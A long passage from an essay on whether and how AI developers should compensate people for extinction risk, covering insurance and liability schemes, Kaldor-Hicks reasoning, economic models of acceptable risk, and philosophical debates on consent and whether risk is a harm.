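A government could also let developers go ahead only if someone can pay for an accident. Under the insurance rule that Weil proposed in 2024, a developer would have to buy coverage that grows with its system's dangerous abilities, or raise enough capital from investors to cover the losses. Suppose the $10 million firm had to hold $1 billion before it could operate. Its investors could then lose the whole $1 billion in an accident, so the 1-in-1,000 risk would cost them $1 million a year on average, and they would want the $200,000 precaution. If no accident happened, they would keep the capital and the people at risk would receive none of it. A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, would require the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

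Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with bills that would let developers choose and pay private auditors. An auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. However, Weil thinks this incentive fails for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers a system with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. The insurer is as judgment-proof as the $10 million firm, and its premium would cover about 1% of the expected harm.

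Insurers don't seem eager to take on even that much. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes them as pulling back from AI. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance had not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Legal penalties are low too. California's 2025 law on advanced AI limits them to $1 million per violation, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

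Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors, as they already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest from the developer. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests interest of 10% to 14% a year, with higher rates for developers that score worse on an independent safety index. Five companies each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

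The interest rate would give a developer a reason to improve its safety score, but the amounts are tiny compared with the danger. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 32,000 times the larger amount. Investors also wouldn't demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, because those who bought the bonds would be no worse off afterward than those who hadn't. Any protection against extinction would have to come from the safety index.

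A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani have since proposed one for AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's accidents, and pool safety research. If five equal members shared a $1 billion loss, each would pay $200 million, so each would have a reason to monitor the others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar case for spreading leftover liability across the leading companies. But a careless member would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, and in Tan's model, a loss that a company bears no matter who causes it doesn't slow the race at all. The mutual's success would therefore depend on whether its members were willing to discipline one another.

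In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes combining private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and a federal backstop for the worst ones. The backstop would help survivors get paid, but it would weaken the charge on developers unless the government set a price for it that rose with the risk.

All these schemes need an estimate of what a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government require insurers to produce one every year. The Treasury already does this for terrorism. In its 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider, and insurers must work out how much each party would pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole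 terrorism insurance program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

Such estimates would help in setting Trout's fee, but they cover only what a disaster would cost if it happened. Someone still has to estimate how likely it is. Insurers also know much more about damage to data centers than about human extinction.

### What the people at risk would still lack

Even a perfect charge would leave some danger. Suppose a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, and a training run will still cause $2 billion of expected harm. If the developer expects to make $5 billion, it will pay the $2 billion and go ahead. A farmer in Kenya bears about 25 cents of that expected harm if everyone's share is equal. Nobody asked him whether 25 cents would be enough compensation, and he doesn't receive the money.

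Charging developers can send the money to people other than those who bear most of the risk. If the United States collected the fee, American taxpayers or American laboratories would receive the money, although most of the people in danger are foreigners. Under Weil's scheme, the hundred trial participants would share $2 billion for a risk to eight billion people. Hanson later noted that much of the money from his formula should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims, but he didn't say who that would be.

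A fair reply is that sending the farmer 25 cents would cost more than it was worth, and that he would gain more from $2 billion of good safety research. This is convincing for small charges, but less so at $2,500 a year, which is each person's share when Scott Alexander's method is applied to Evan Hubinger's forecast. However, no developer could pay the total of $20 trillion a year, so a charge of that size would stop the project and remove the danger the farmer was to be paid for.

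Dividing the money among everyone at risk falls between these extremes. Someone who cares only about deterrence has no objection to it in principle, but Soares would still object if the farmer's share was less than the farmer would have accepted.

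## The view that it is enough if the winners could pay

Most big economic changes hurt somebody, and governments rarely compensate all the losers. When Britain repealed its Corn Laws in 1846 and let in cheap foreign grain, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost income. Many economists would count the repeal as an improvement if the bread buyers gained enough to repay the landowners and still come out ahead, even if nobody made the payment. By the same reasoning, AI developers might owe nothing to a farmer in Kenya, or to the tax office, as long as the people who gain from AI could afford to compensate the people who lose.

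### Kaldor, Hicks and the Corn Laws

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in separate papers in 1939. At the time, some economists doubted that they could recommend any policy, because they had no scientific way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. He thought an economist who judged a policy by his own values was acting as a prophet or a social reformer. Adding up everybody's satisfaction instead meant deciding how much weight to give each person, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

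The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* says Roy Harrod had argued that the repeal of the Corn Laws counted as a gain only if economists treated landlords and everyone else as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that economists didn't need to compare people. Suppose a reform would make Adam $100 richer and Eve $60 poorer. Adam could give Eve $70, which would leave him $30 ahead and her $10 ahead, so the reform passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If he hands over the $70, the reform is also a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The reform still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if he keeps the money and Eve is left $60 poorer.

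According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought that whether to pay the landlords was "a political question" on which economists had no special authority. Hicks didn't recommend always paying the losers either, but he wanted economists to say more about what compensation would be suitable.

The best reason for not insisting on payment is that people live through many reforms. Suppose there are 100 like this one, and chance decides each time whether Adam or Eve gains. On average, Eve would end up $2,000 ahead, and the chance that she loses money overall is less than 1%. Hicks later argued similarly that if a community made every change that passed this test, almost everyone would probably end up better off. Compensation also costs money to arrange. If working out Eve's loss and getting the money to her cost $50, that would be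 more than the reform's $40 overall gain, and a government that insisted on compensation would have to drop the reform.

This argument is persuasive for tariffs and new roads but much less so for AI, because gains and losses can't even out over a hundred gambles if the first one kills everybody. It also assumes that people take turns losing. If every reform favored Adam, Eve would be $6,000 poorer after 100 of them, even though each one passed the test.

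### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He imagines a planner who adds up everyone's expected well-being. Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid adding up different people's well-being, but that matters little here because everyone alive in the model has the same income and faces the same risk.

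In Jones's first model, an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so the planner should switch it on. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and the planner should leave it off.

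As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. The planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% growth. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists measure by risk aversion.

At a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, extra money loses its value much faster. If the average American today has 6 units of well-being, doubling consumption brings the total to 6.5, and unlimited wealth brings it only to 7. The planner then runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction.

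In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
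|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, longer lives make far more difference than unlimited wealth. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person who is already rich gains little from another million dollars, but another decade of life is still worth about as much as the decade before it.

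The planner would accept so much risk mostly because people would live longer. After allowing for births, Jones gives each future year 1% less weight than the one before, and deaths take off another 1%. If well-being per person never changed, the whole future would be worth 1/0.02, or 50, years like this one. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about 50, so the planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives alone, and growth would raise that by only a few percentage points. People alive today bear the risk but get only part of the gain, because Jones keeps the birth rate the same, so the population grows faster and some of the gain goes to people who don't exist yet.

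Whether a planner would accept AI depends more on whether it lowers the death rate than on how much richer it makes people. If Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10% is right, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would reject an AI that brought only growth but accept one that also halved the death rate.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits on acceptable risk. In their preferred case, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. With log utility the limit is about 45%. At a risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

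The gap arises partly because these figures leave out longer lives, but mostly because the two models differ on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, life is already almost as good as money can make it, so AI can improve it very little. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the poorest countries. Using 50 instead of 47,000 in Growiec and Prettner's formula would raise the limit in their preferred case from 0.28% to about 9%. Neither limit seems reliable enough to base a decision on.

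Somebody would also have to choose the level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide for everyone, and that such people seem unusually willing to gamble. A leader with log utility might take a 40% risk that most people would refuse.

A gamble can also pass the test only because the alternative is poor. In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, let it keep growing by 2% a year. With nearly log utility, this cut the optimal number of years to run the AI from 37 to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. A safer AI would be an even better alternative. Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In 2025, Jones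 studied how much the world should spend on reducing the risk.

### Whether the benefits are the payment

Some people go further and think that developers need not pay anyone because AI's benefits already compensate people for the risk. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could pay, but this claim requires the benefits to reach everyone at risk and to be large enough to make the risk worth bearing.

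The best support for this view comes from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although the paper is about when to build superintelligence, not who owes what. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation or wait to die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, so that everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

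These limits apply when the alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom also considers cases where developers can wait to build a safer one. In most of them, the best delay is no more than a few years, because people keep dying of other causes while developers wait.

However, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of people a year. Suppose waiting five years would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. At a death rate of 2.5%, only 84% of people would survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 90% if developers launched immediately. At 0.8%, about 91% would survive, so waiting would be slightly better. Far fewer people die during short delays than Bostrom's model implies, because most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying in the next five.

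People who are old or ill have the most to gain from speed. An 80-year-old with nine years left loses 0.9 years on average to a 10% risk of extinction, and a treatment that gave her one more year would make up for it. A child with 70 years left loses seven, and would need almost eight more. But the 80-year-old gains only if the treatment comes in time. If it takes 15 years to discover, test and produce, she will probably have died by then, after bearing the risk without benefiting. Bostrom himself points out that new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

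Older people may not want the bargain either. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most people, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Some people care more about their grandchildren's chances than about their own, though Bostrom notes that the young also have parents they would like to save. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people also have preferences that a count of life-years misses, such as wanting the world not to end.

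Both Jones and Bostrom think poor people have more reason to accept the risk. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, the average American would accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumed half as much would accept 4%, because extra money would do more for them. Bostrom adds that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favor an earlier launch for the same reason.

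This works only if the growth reaches the people who need it. Suppose the farmer in Kenya can't afford the new treatments, and his income would grow by 2% a year with or without AI. He gains nothing from a successful launch, so he should accept no risk, yet he is as likely to die as the developer's shareholders. Bostrom sets aside the wider question of who gets the benefits.

A successful launch could even make some people poorer. Growiec and Prettner, like a commenter on Soares's post, expect AI would eventually outcompete people at every job. Someone who lives on wages would lose their income in the scenario in which they were supposed to be paid, unless somebody sent them a share of the profits. AI would still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because its owners could easily afford to send them that share.

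### Objections to the test

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that compensation doesn't help the losers unless it is paid. If the winners do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement, and we don't need the Kaldor-Hicks test to justify it. If they don't, Eve is still $60 poorer, even though Adam could have paid her.

Defenders of the test reply that governments can adopt the policies that produce the most wealth and use taxes to help the losers separately, which is often cheaper than designing every policy around them. This is a good reply when winners and losers live under the same government. British landowners had plenty of influence in Parliament and could ask it for help. But the farmer in Kenya can't vote in the United States, and there is no world government to tax American shareholders on his behalf.

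The test also gives more weight to people with more money. A policy that gave a billionaire $2 million and took $1,000 from each of 1,000 farmers would pass, because the gain would be twice the loss. Yet the billionaire would barely notice the money, while each farmer might lose a year's income. Measuring gains and losses in dollars therefore comes close to deciding how much each person counts, which Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid.

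In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose Adam thinks an apple is worth two loaves of bread, while Eve thinks a loaf is worth two apples. At first the economy produces 10 apples and 4 loaves. Adam has 2 apples and Eve has the rest. A reform changes output to 4 apples and 10 loaves, and leaves Eve with 2 loaves and Adam with the rest.

After the reform, Adam could give Eve 6 loaves. She would then have 8 loaves, which she likes exactly as much as what she had before, and he would have 4 apples and 2 loaves instead of his original 2 apples, so the reform passes. Now suppose they consider undoing it. Eve could give Adam 6 of her 8 apples, which would leave him with 8 apples, as good to him as the 4 apples and 8 loaves he had under the reform. She would keep 2 apples and 4 loaves, which is far better than the 2 loaves she had under the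 reform. Undoing the reform passes too, so each situation counts as better than the other.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and undoing it fails. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that Paul Samuelson thought this was still too weak, because it takes the existing distribution of goods as its starting point. He would call a change an improvement only if it made everyone better off than before for every way of dividing the goods.

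Scitovsky's problem is probably less serious for AI than Sen's. In Scitovsky's example, the reform makes one good scarcer, whereas a superintelligence that worked as intended might make nearly everything more plentiful. The obvious exception is safety, which people can't transfer to one another.

A more basic difficulty is that extinction would leave no winners to compensate anyone. Supporters of the test can answer that it should apply to people's prospects before the outcome is known. At that point, patients hoping for a cure and the developer's investors expect to gain a great deal, so one can ask whether they could compensate the people who expect to lose.

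The wealth that is supposed to make compensation affordable doesn't exist yet. A plan to pay out of AI's future profits has the same weakness as the extra 1% of the universe in Scott Alexander's example, because people would be paid only if they survived. The bridge painter might agree to collect his hazard pay after finishing the bridge alive if the sum was large enough, since a 90% chance of $1,000 is worth $900 on average, but he would have none of it to spend while he was in danger. If the winners had to pay beforehand, the $20 trillion a year that follows from Hubinger's forecast would take a fifth of everything the world produces.

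## The view that no payment makes the risk permissible

If the bridge painter falls and dies, his hazard pay is no use to him. Some people conclude that money is the wrong remedy for a serious risk of death, and that developers may not risk everyone's life however much they pay. They can argue that no payment makes up for being killed, or that payment doesn't make the risk permissible unless the people at risk agree to it.

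### Broome's objection to pricing a death

John Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, assumed that a project's winners actually pay its losers, so Sen's complaint about the Kaldor-Hicks test didn't arise. If the winners compensate every loser in full and still gain, nobody is worse off. But suppose the project will immediately kill a particular woman who can't leave money to anyone. No finite sum could compensate her, so her death counts as an infinite cost, which would outweigh even the relief of great suffering for millions of people. Broome thought this conclusion was obviously wrong.

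Economists such as E. J. Mishan avoided the problem by pricing the risk of death instead. Suppose building a tunnel will kill one of its 10,000 workers, and nobody knows which one. If each worker accepts $500 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the death costs the project $5 million. Broome thought this took unfair advantage of the workers' ignorance, because the worker who will die accepts $500 but would refuse any offer if he knew he was the one.

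In one of Broome's examples, a government is thinking of closing the only clinic that treats a rare disease, which is fatal without treatment. Only a government laboratory can diagnose the disease. If officials ask people to agree to the closure before the test results arrive, everyone will accept a small payment, because each person has only a small chance of being ill. If officials wait a day, until people know their results, those who are ill will refuse any payment. Officials could also read the results, keep them secret and still buy everyone's agreement cheaply, but the closure would kill the same people in each case.

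Pricing the risk can also favor the deadlier of two projects. Killing one person whose name we know would have an infinite cost, while killing a thousand people whose names we don't know would have a finite one. The costs differ because in the second case we don't know who will die, and Broome wrote that "to know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance." If people ignore any risk as small as one in ten million, a project that killed five people at random in a country of 50 million would be recorded as costing nothing.

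Broome didn't conclude that a project that kills someone is always wrong. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, but that would only mean that roses are a poor measure of large losses, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Broome thought money was a poor measure of death in the same way. A project can be worth a death, but its supporters can't justify it by saying that the payments left nobody worse off.

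### What economists replied

James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied to Broome in 1979 that the only test of a project is whether everyone it affects agrees to it. In their view, if all 10,000 tunnel workers know that one of them will die and take the $500 anyway, nobody else has the right to overrule them. Usher (1985) quoted this reply in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector* and wrote that Buchanan and Faith were right and Broome was wrong. Jones-Lee (1979), who had helped to develop the pricing of small risks, also criticized Broome in *Trying to value a life*.

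A tunnel worker can compare the pay with the danger and look for another job, so his agreement matters a good deal. But it doesn't protect him from harm. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Time* describes a man named Eric who is about to step onto a bridge that looks sound but will collapse under him. His decision is sensible given what he knows, yet anyone who knew the truth and cared about him would run to stop him. Adler still thinks a real agreement has some moral force of its own, but he denies this of an agreement that people merely would have made. A company that only estimates what people would accept therefore can't rely on Buchanan and Faith's reply.

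Other economists think the trouble comes from adding up money instead of well-being. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) gives an example in which a project will kill one of two men. Each has $100,000, would otherwise certainly survive, and cares only about money he lives to spend. While neither knows who will die, each will accept $100,000, because an even chance of living with $200,000 is as good on average as certainly living with $100,000. Once they find out, the survivor needs no payment and the other man will refuse any amount. Their total expected well-being hasn't changed, but the total payment they require has jumped because a dollar is worth very little to someone who will probably die before spending it.

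In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) now makes much the same point himself. He says that a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death, but that the payment people need rises faster than the risk. Either man in the example would want about $10 for a 1-in-10,000 risk and $11,111 for a 10% risk, which is 1,111 times as much money for 1,000 times the risk. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, had already concluded that pricing deaths in advance is legitimate when the risks are small but not when they are large, and a 10% chance of extinction is large.

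Measuring a project's effects in well-being instead of money can make the verdicts before and after a death agree. In *Life and Death Choices*, a textbook chapter, a project gives 100 people $15,000 each but kills one more of them than would otherwise die. Each would accept $10,000 for the extra 1% risk, so the project looks worthwhile beforehand. Afterwards it does not, because the victim would have needed $11 million to accept death and the project brings in only $1.5 million. The victim's price is finite because people in this model care what their heirs receive. In the chapter's units of well-being, however, the money adds about 42 per person, or 4,189 in total, and a death removes 3,162 whoever dies. The net gain is therefore 1,027 both before and after. The chapter mentions Alistair Ulph as a source of this solution, although Hammitt and Treich read him as blaming the paradox on the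 utilitarian framework itself.

Under this accounting, nobody has compensated the victim for her death. A utilitarian can say that the project was worth her death, but that does not mean she was fairly paid for it.

### When everybody would be the victim

In each of Broome's examples, somebody is going to die, but people don't know who. With extinction, we could list all the victims today, but we don't know whether it will happen.

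On a hypothetical island of 1,000 people, one project is certain to kill 100 of them at random, and another has a 10% chance of killing them all. Each islander faces a 10% risk of death either way. A government that pays the islanders to accept the first project knows when it pays that 100 of them will be killed. With the second, there is a 90% chance that nobody will be. Broome's main complaint, that the government exploits people's ignorance of who will die, doesn't apply to the second project.

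The islanders would still be choosing without knowing whether they will die. Broome thought that we could often learn more about the future by looking more closely at the present, and this may well be true of AI. A developer might have trained a superintelligence but not released it, and the system might already have goals that would lead it to kill everyone. People who accept $2,500 for what they believe is a 10% risk would refuse any sum if they knew those goals. So it seems that the developer should investigate as thoroughly as it can, and publish what it finds, before it asks anyone to agree. If it knew that the system was more dangerous than the public believed and didn't say so, it would be acting like the officials who kept the test results secret.

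Broome's point about infinite costs is harder to use here. If every death has an infinite cost in money, then so does any chance of extinction, however small. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that even crossing a street has some minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. It would be absurd to forbid crossing the street for that reason. The case against risking everyone's life therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds, and consent is the best candidate.

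### Asking everyone

Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks your permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people his company might endanger.

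An AI developer can't endanger only the people who have sold their permission, because extinction would kill everyone. In the other cases, people who refuse can be kept out of danger. If the driver offered each of his three passengers $1,000 and two accepted, he would have to let the third out before he could permissibly jump the gap. An airline that can't get permission from one household can fly around the house.

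Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and one patient's refusal doesn't stop them from treating the next. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why informed consent is hard to extend to large engineering projects. If everyone affected by a project can veto it, then in practice no project that affects many people can go ahead. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call any weaker requirement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that universal vetoes would halt the kind of technological progress that has created so much wealth.

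He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue, and voters who understood it well. He saw neither in 2025. Such elections would be a great improvement on asking nobody, but an American election would still leave out the farmer in Kenya, and a 51% majority would be risking the lives of the other 49%.

Voters would also need to know how much risk they were approving. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development if its chance of causing extinction was below 2%. Häggström warns that companies might treat a figure like this as acceptable for each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

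Contractualists can limit the veto by counting only reasonable refusals, since they think an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* explains that these principles can require compensation as part of permitting a risky practice, whether one judges the principles by people's prospects or by what actually happens to people. A parent who didn't want her children to face a 10% chance of death would surely have a reasonable complaint, unlike someone who turned down a fair payment only to get a larger one. Adler's objection also applies here, since nobody has actually agreed to the principles.

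A veto can also lead to deaths. One person who blocked superintelligence might deny an 80-year-old the treatments that Bostrom hopes for, even if she would gladly take the risk, and nobody would have asked her to agree to the ban. The usual answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save her, so the developer needs permission and the objector doesn't. Anyone who rejects that distinction will give consent much less weight, because a ban also leaves some people worse off without their agreement.

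### The holdout and the official price

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting a right that people are allowed to sell. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that a court or official sets. You can refuse to sell your house to a neighbor at any price, but if the government needs the land for a road, it can usually take the house and pay you its market value.

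Suppose a company wants to run an experiment that endangers a village of 1,000 people. The experiment is worth $1 million to the company, and each villager would accept $500 for the risk, so the company could pay everyone and keep half the gain. Under a property rule, it needs every villager's signature. Once 999 villagers have signed for $500 each, the last can demand up to $500,500, because the other signatures are worthless without hers. Her neighbors can anticipate this, so they also have a reason to wait. If ten people hold out for $100,000 each, the deal fails, even though everyone could have gained from it.

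Under a liability rule, an official sets the price at $500, the company pays it and the experiment goes ahead. But perhaps one villager wasn't bluffing. She has three small children and wouldn't take the risk for any sum. She gets $500 without having consented, and faces the same danger as everyone else. The official would struggle to tell her apart from a neighbor who only wanted more money, and the rule doesn't require him to try.

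A property rule for extinction risk would amount to a ban, because everyone exposed would have to consent. Even if only one person in a million refused every offer, 8,000 people would refuse. Soares describes apocalypse insurance as buying permission, but it would be a liability rule if an authority set the premium and let any company that paid it go ahead. Trout's fee is also an official price, as are Weil's damages, which a court would set.

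Calabresi and Melamed also recognized inalienable rights, which the holder may not sell even if she wants to. People can't sell themselves into slavery, and most countries don't let them sell a kidney. Someone who thinks no payment could make it permissible to gamble with everybody's life might consider the right not to be part of that gamble inalienable. The law would then forbid the deal even if every adult on Earth had signed it. Overriding their consent needs a justification, and the most obvious one is that the deal would also endanger people who can't sign.

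### People who can't agree to the deal

More than two billion of the people at risk are children. Parents often accept small risks on a child's behalf, such as the drive to school, and the child usually benefits. They have much less freedom to accept serious dangers to the child for someone else's benefit. American rules on medical research generally let parents enroll a child in a study that won't help the child only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. A 10% chance of death would be far over that limit. If the developer paid the parents, they would be collecting money for a danger to their child. The developer could instead put the money in a trust until the child turned 18, but a five-year-old would then face 13 years of risk before she could spend any of it.

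People who don't exist yet can't agree to anything. A developer could set up a fund for everyone born in the 2050s, but it could never pay people who were never born because of a catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about whether people lose anything by never being born. If people do lose something, an advance payment can't make up for it.

Some adults can't take part either. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and drive outsiders away, have no use for dollars, and nobody could explain the offer to them. Others would understand the offer and refuse it, some because they wouldn't accept the risk at any price. A mother might be willing to accept payment for the risk to herself but think she has no right to accept it for the risk to her daughter.

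If the developer went ahead anyway, it should probably still pay these people, since otherwise those with the strongest objections would receive the least. Accepting the money wouldn't mean they had consented to the risk, just as a man who accepts damages from the person who stole his car hasn't consented to the theft.

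## Whether exposure to risk is a loss in itself

Suppose a developer builds a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and it turns out to be safe. A farmer in Kenya never hears about it, and his health, family and crops are the same as if the developer had never started. If the developer had sent him $2,500 beforehand, it is hard to say what loss the money would have made up for.

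A payment could cover the chance of death, the fear it causes, or the plans and precautions people change because of it. The farmer faced only the chance of death. His cousin in Nairobi, who read Evan Hubinger's forecast and slept badly for a year, also felt the fear. A nurse who turned down a place at medical school because she doubted she would live to practice gave up a better career. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) separates the claim that risk is itself a harm from the claim that it has harmful effects. Few people would deny that bad sleep and a lost career are harms, so the dispute is about whether the risk alone harmed the farmer.

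### The sleeping housemate

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who creeps into her housemate's room at night, points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Suppose the housemate never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the woman did something terrible, but it is less clear that the housemate is worse off than if she had been left alone, which is the usual test of harm.

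The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is a harm. People don't want to be in danger, and on many theories a person's life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants, even if she doesn't know it. For example, a man who wants a faithful wife doesn't get what he wants if she is secretly having an affair. So Finkelstein's view can cover the housemate and the farmer, as long as they would have objected if asked.

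Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, denies that risk is a harm in itself. He points out that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can accept this. On her view, an 80-year-old who would gladly gamble on a cure for aging has lost nothing, and a developer would owe him nothing for the risk.

Perry's side has a better argument. Someone who knew every fact about the revolver would know whether the bullet was in line with the barrel. If it wasn't, she could watch the woman pull the trigger without worrying about the housemate. The risk disappears once we know enough, much as it did in Broome's examples. Bowen answers on Finkelstein's behalf that a person can be well informed about a gamble without knowing how it will end. She can know that the gun has six chambers and one bullet, and still not want anyone to point it at her. This reply explains how a well-informed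 person can still face a risk, but it doesn't explain why, now that we know the outcome, we should judge how someone's life went by what she would have wanted beforehand.

Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that which assumptions to use in describing a risk is a moral question. This could matter a great deal for AI. If a developer's engineers privately put the danger at 10% while the public believes it is 1%, someone has to decide which figure describes the risk the farmer faced.

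Bowen's own objection to Finkelstein is that people mostly want to avoid danger because they want to avoid injury. Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes, the snow does him no good. In the same way, the housemate wanted to avoid the risk only because she didn't want to be shot. Since nobody shot her, Bowen's argument implies that the risk itself did her no harm.

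A lottery ticket raises the same difficulty. If a stranger secretly buys you a ticket, it loses, and he throws it away, he hardly seems to have benefited you. If so, a risk that never led to harm seems not to have made you worse off either. Before the draw, though, you could have sold the ticket. Finkelstein's view is much more plausible while the outcome is still open, which is when a developer would have to pay.

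Bowen allows that risk might harm any people who want safety for its own sake. But it would be strange if the woman with the revolver harmed only housemates with that unusual preference. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a view like Finkelstein's against such objections, but acknowledges that most writers reject it.

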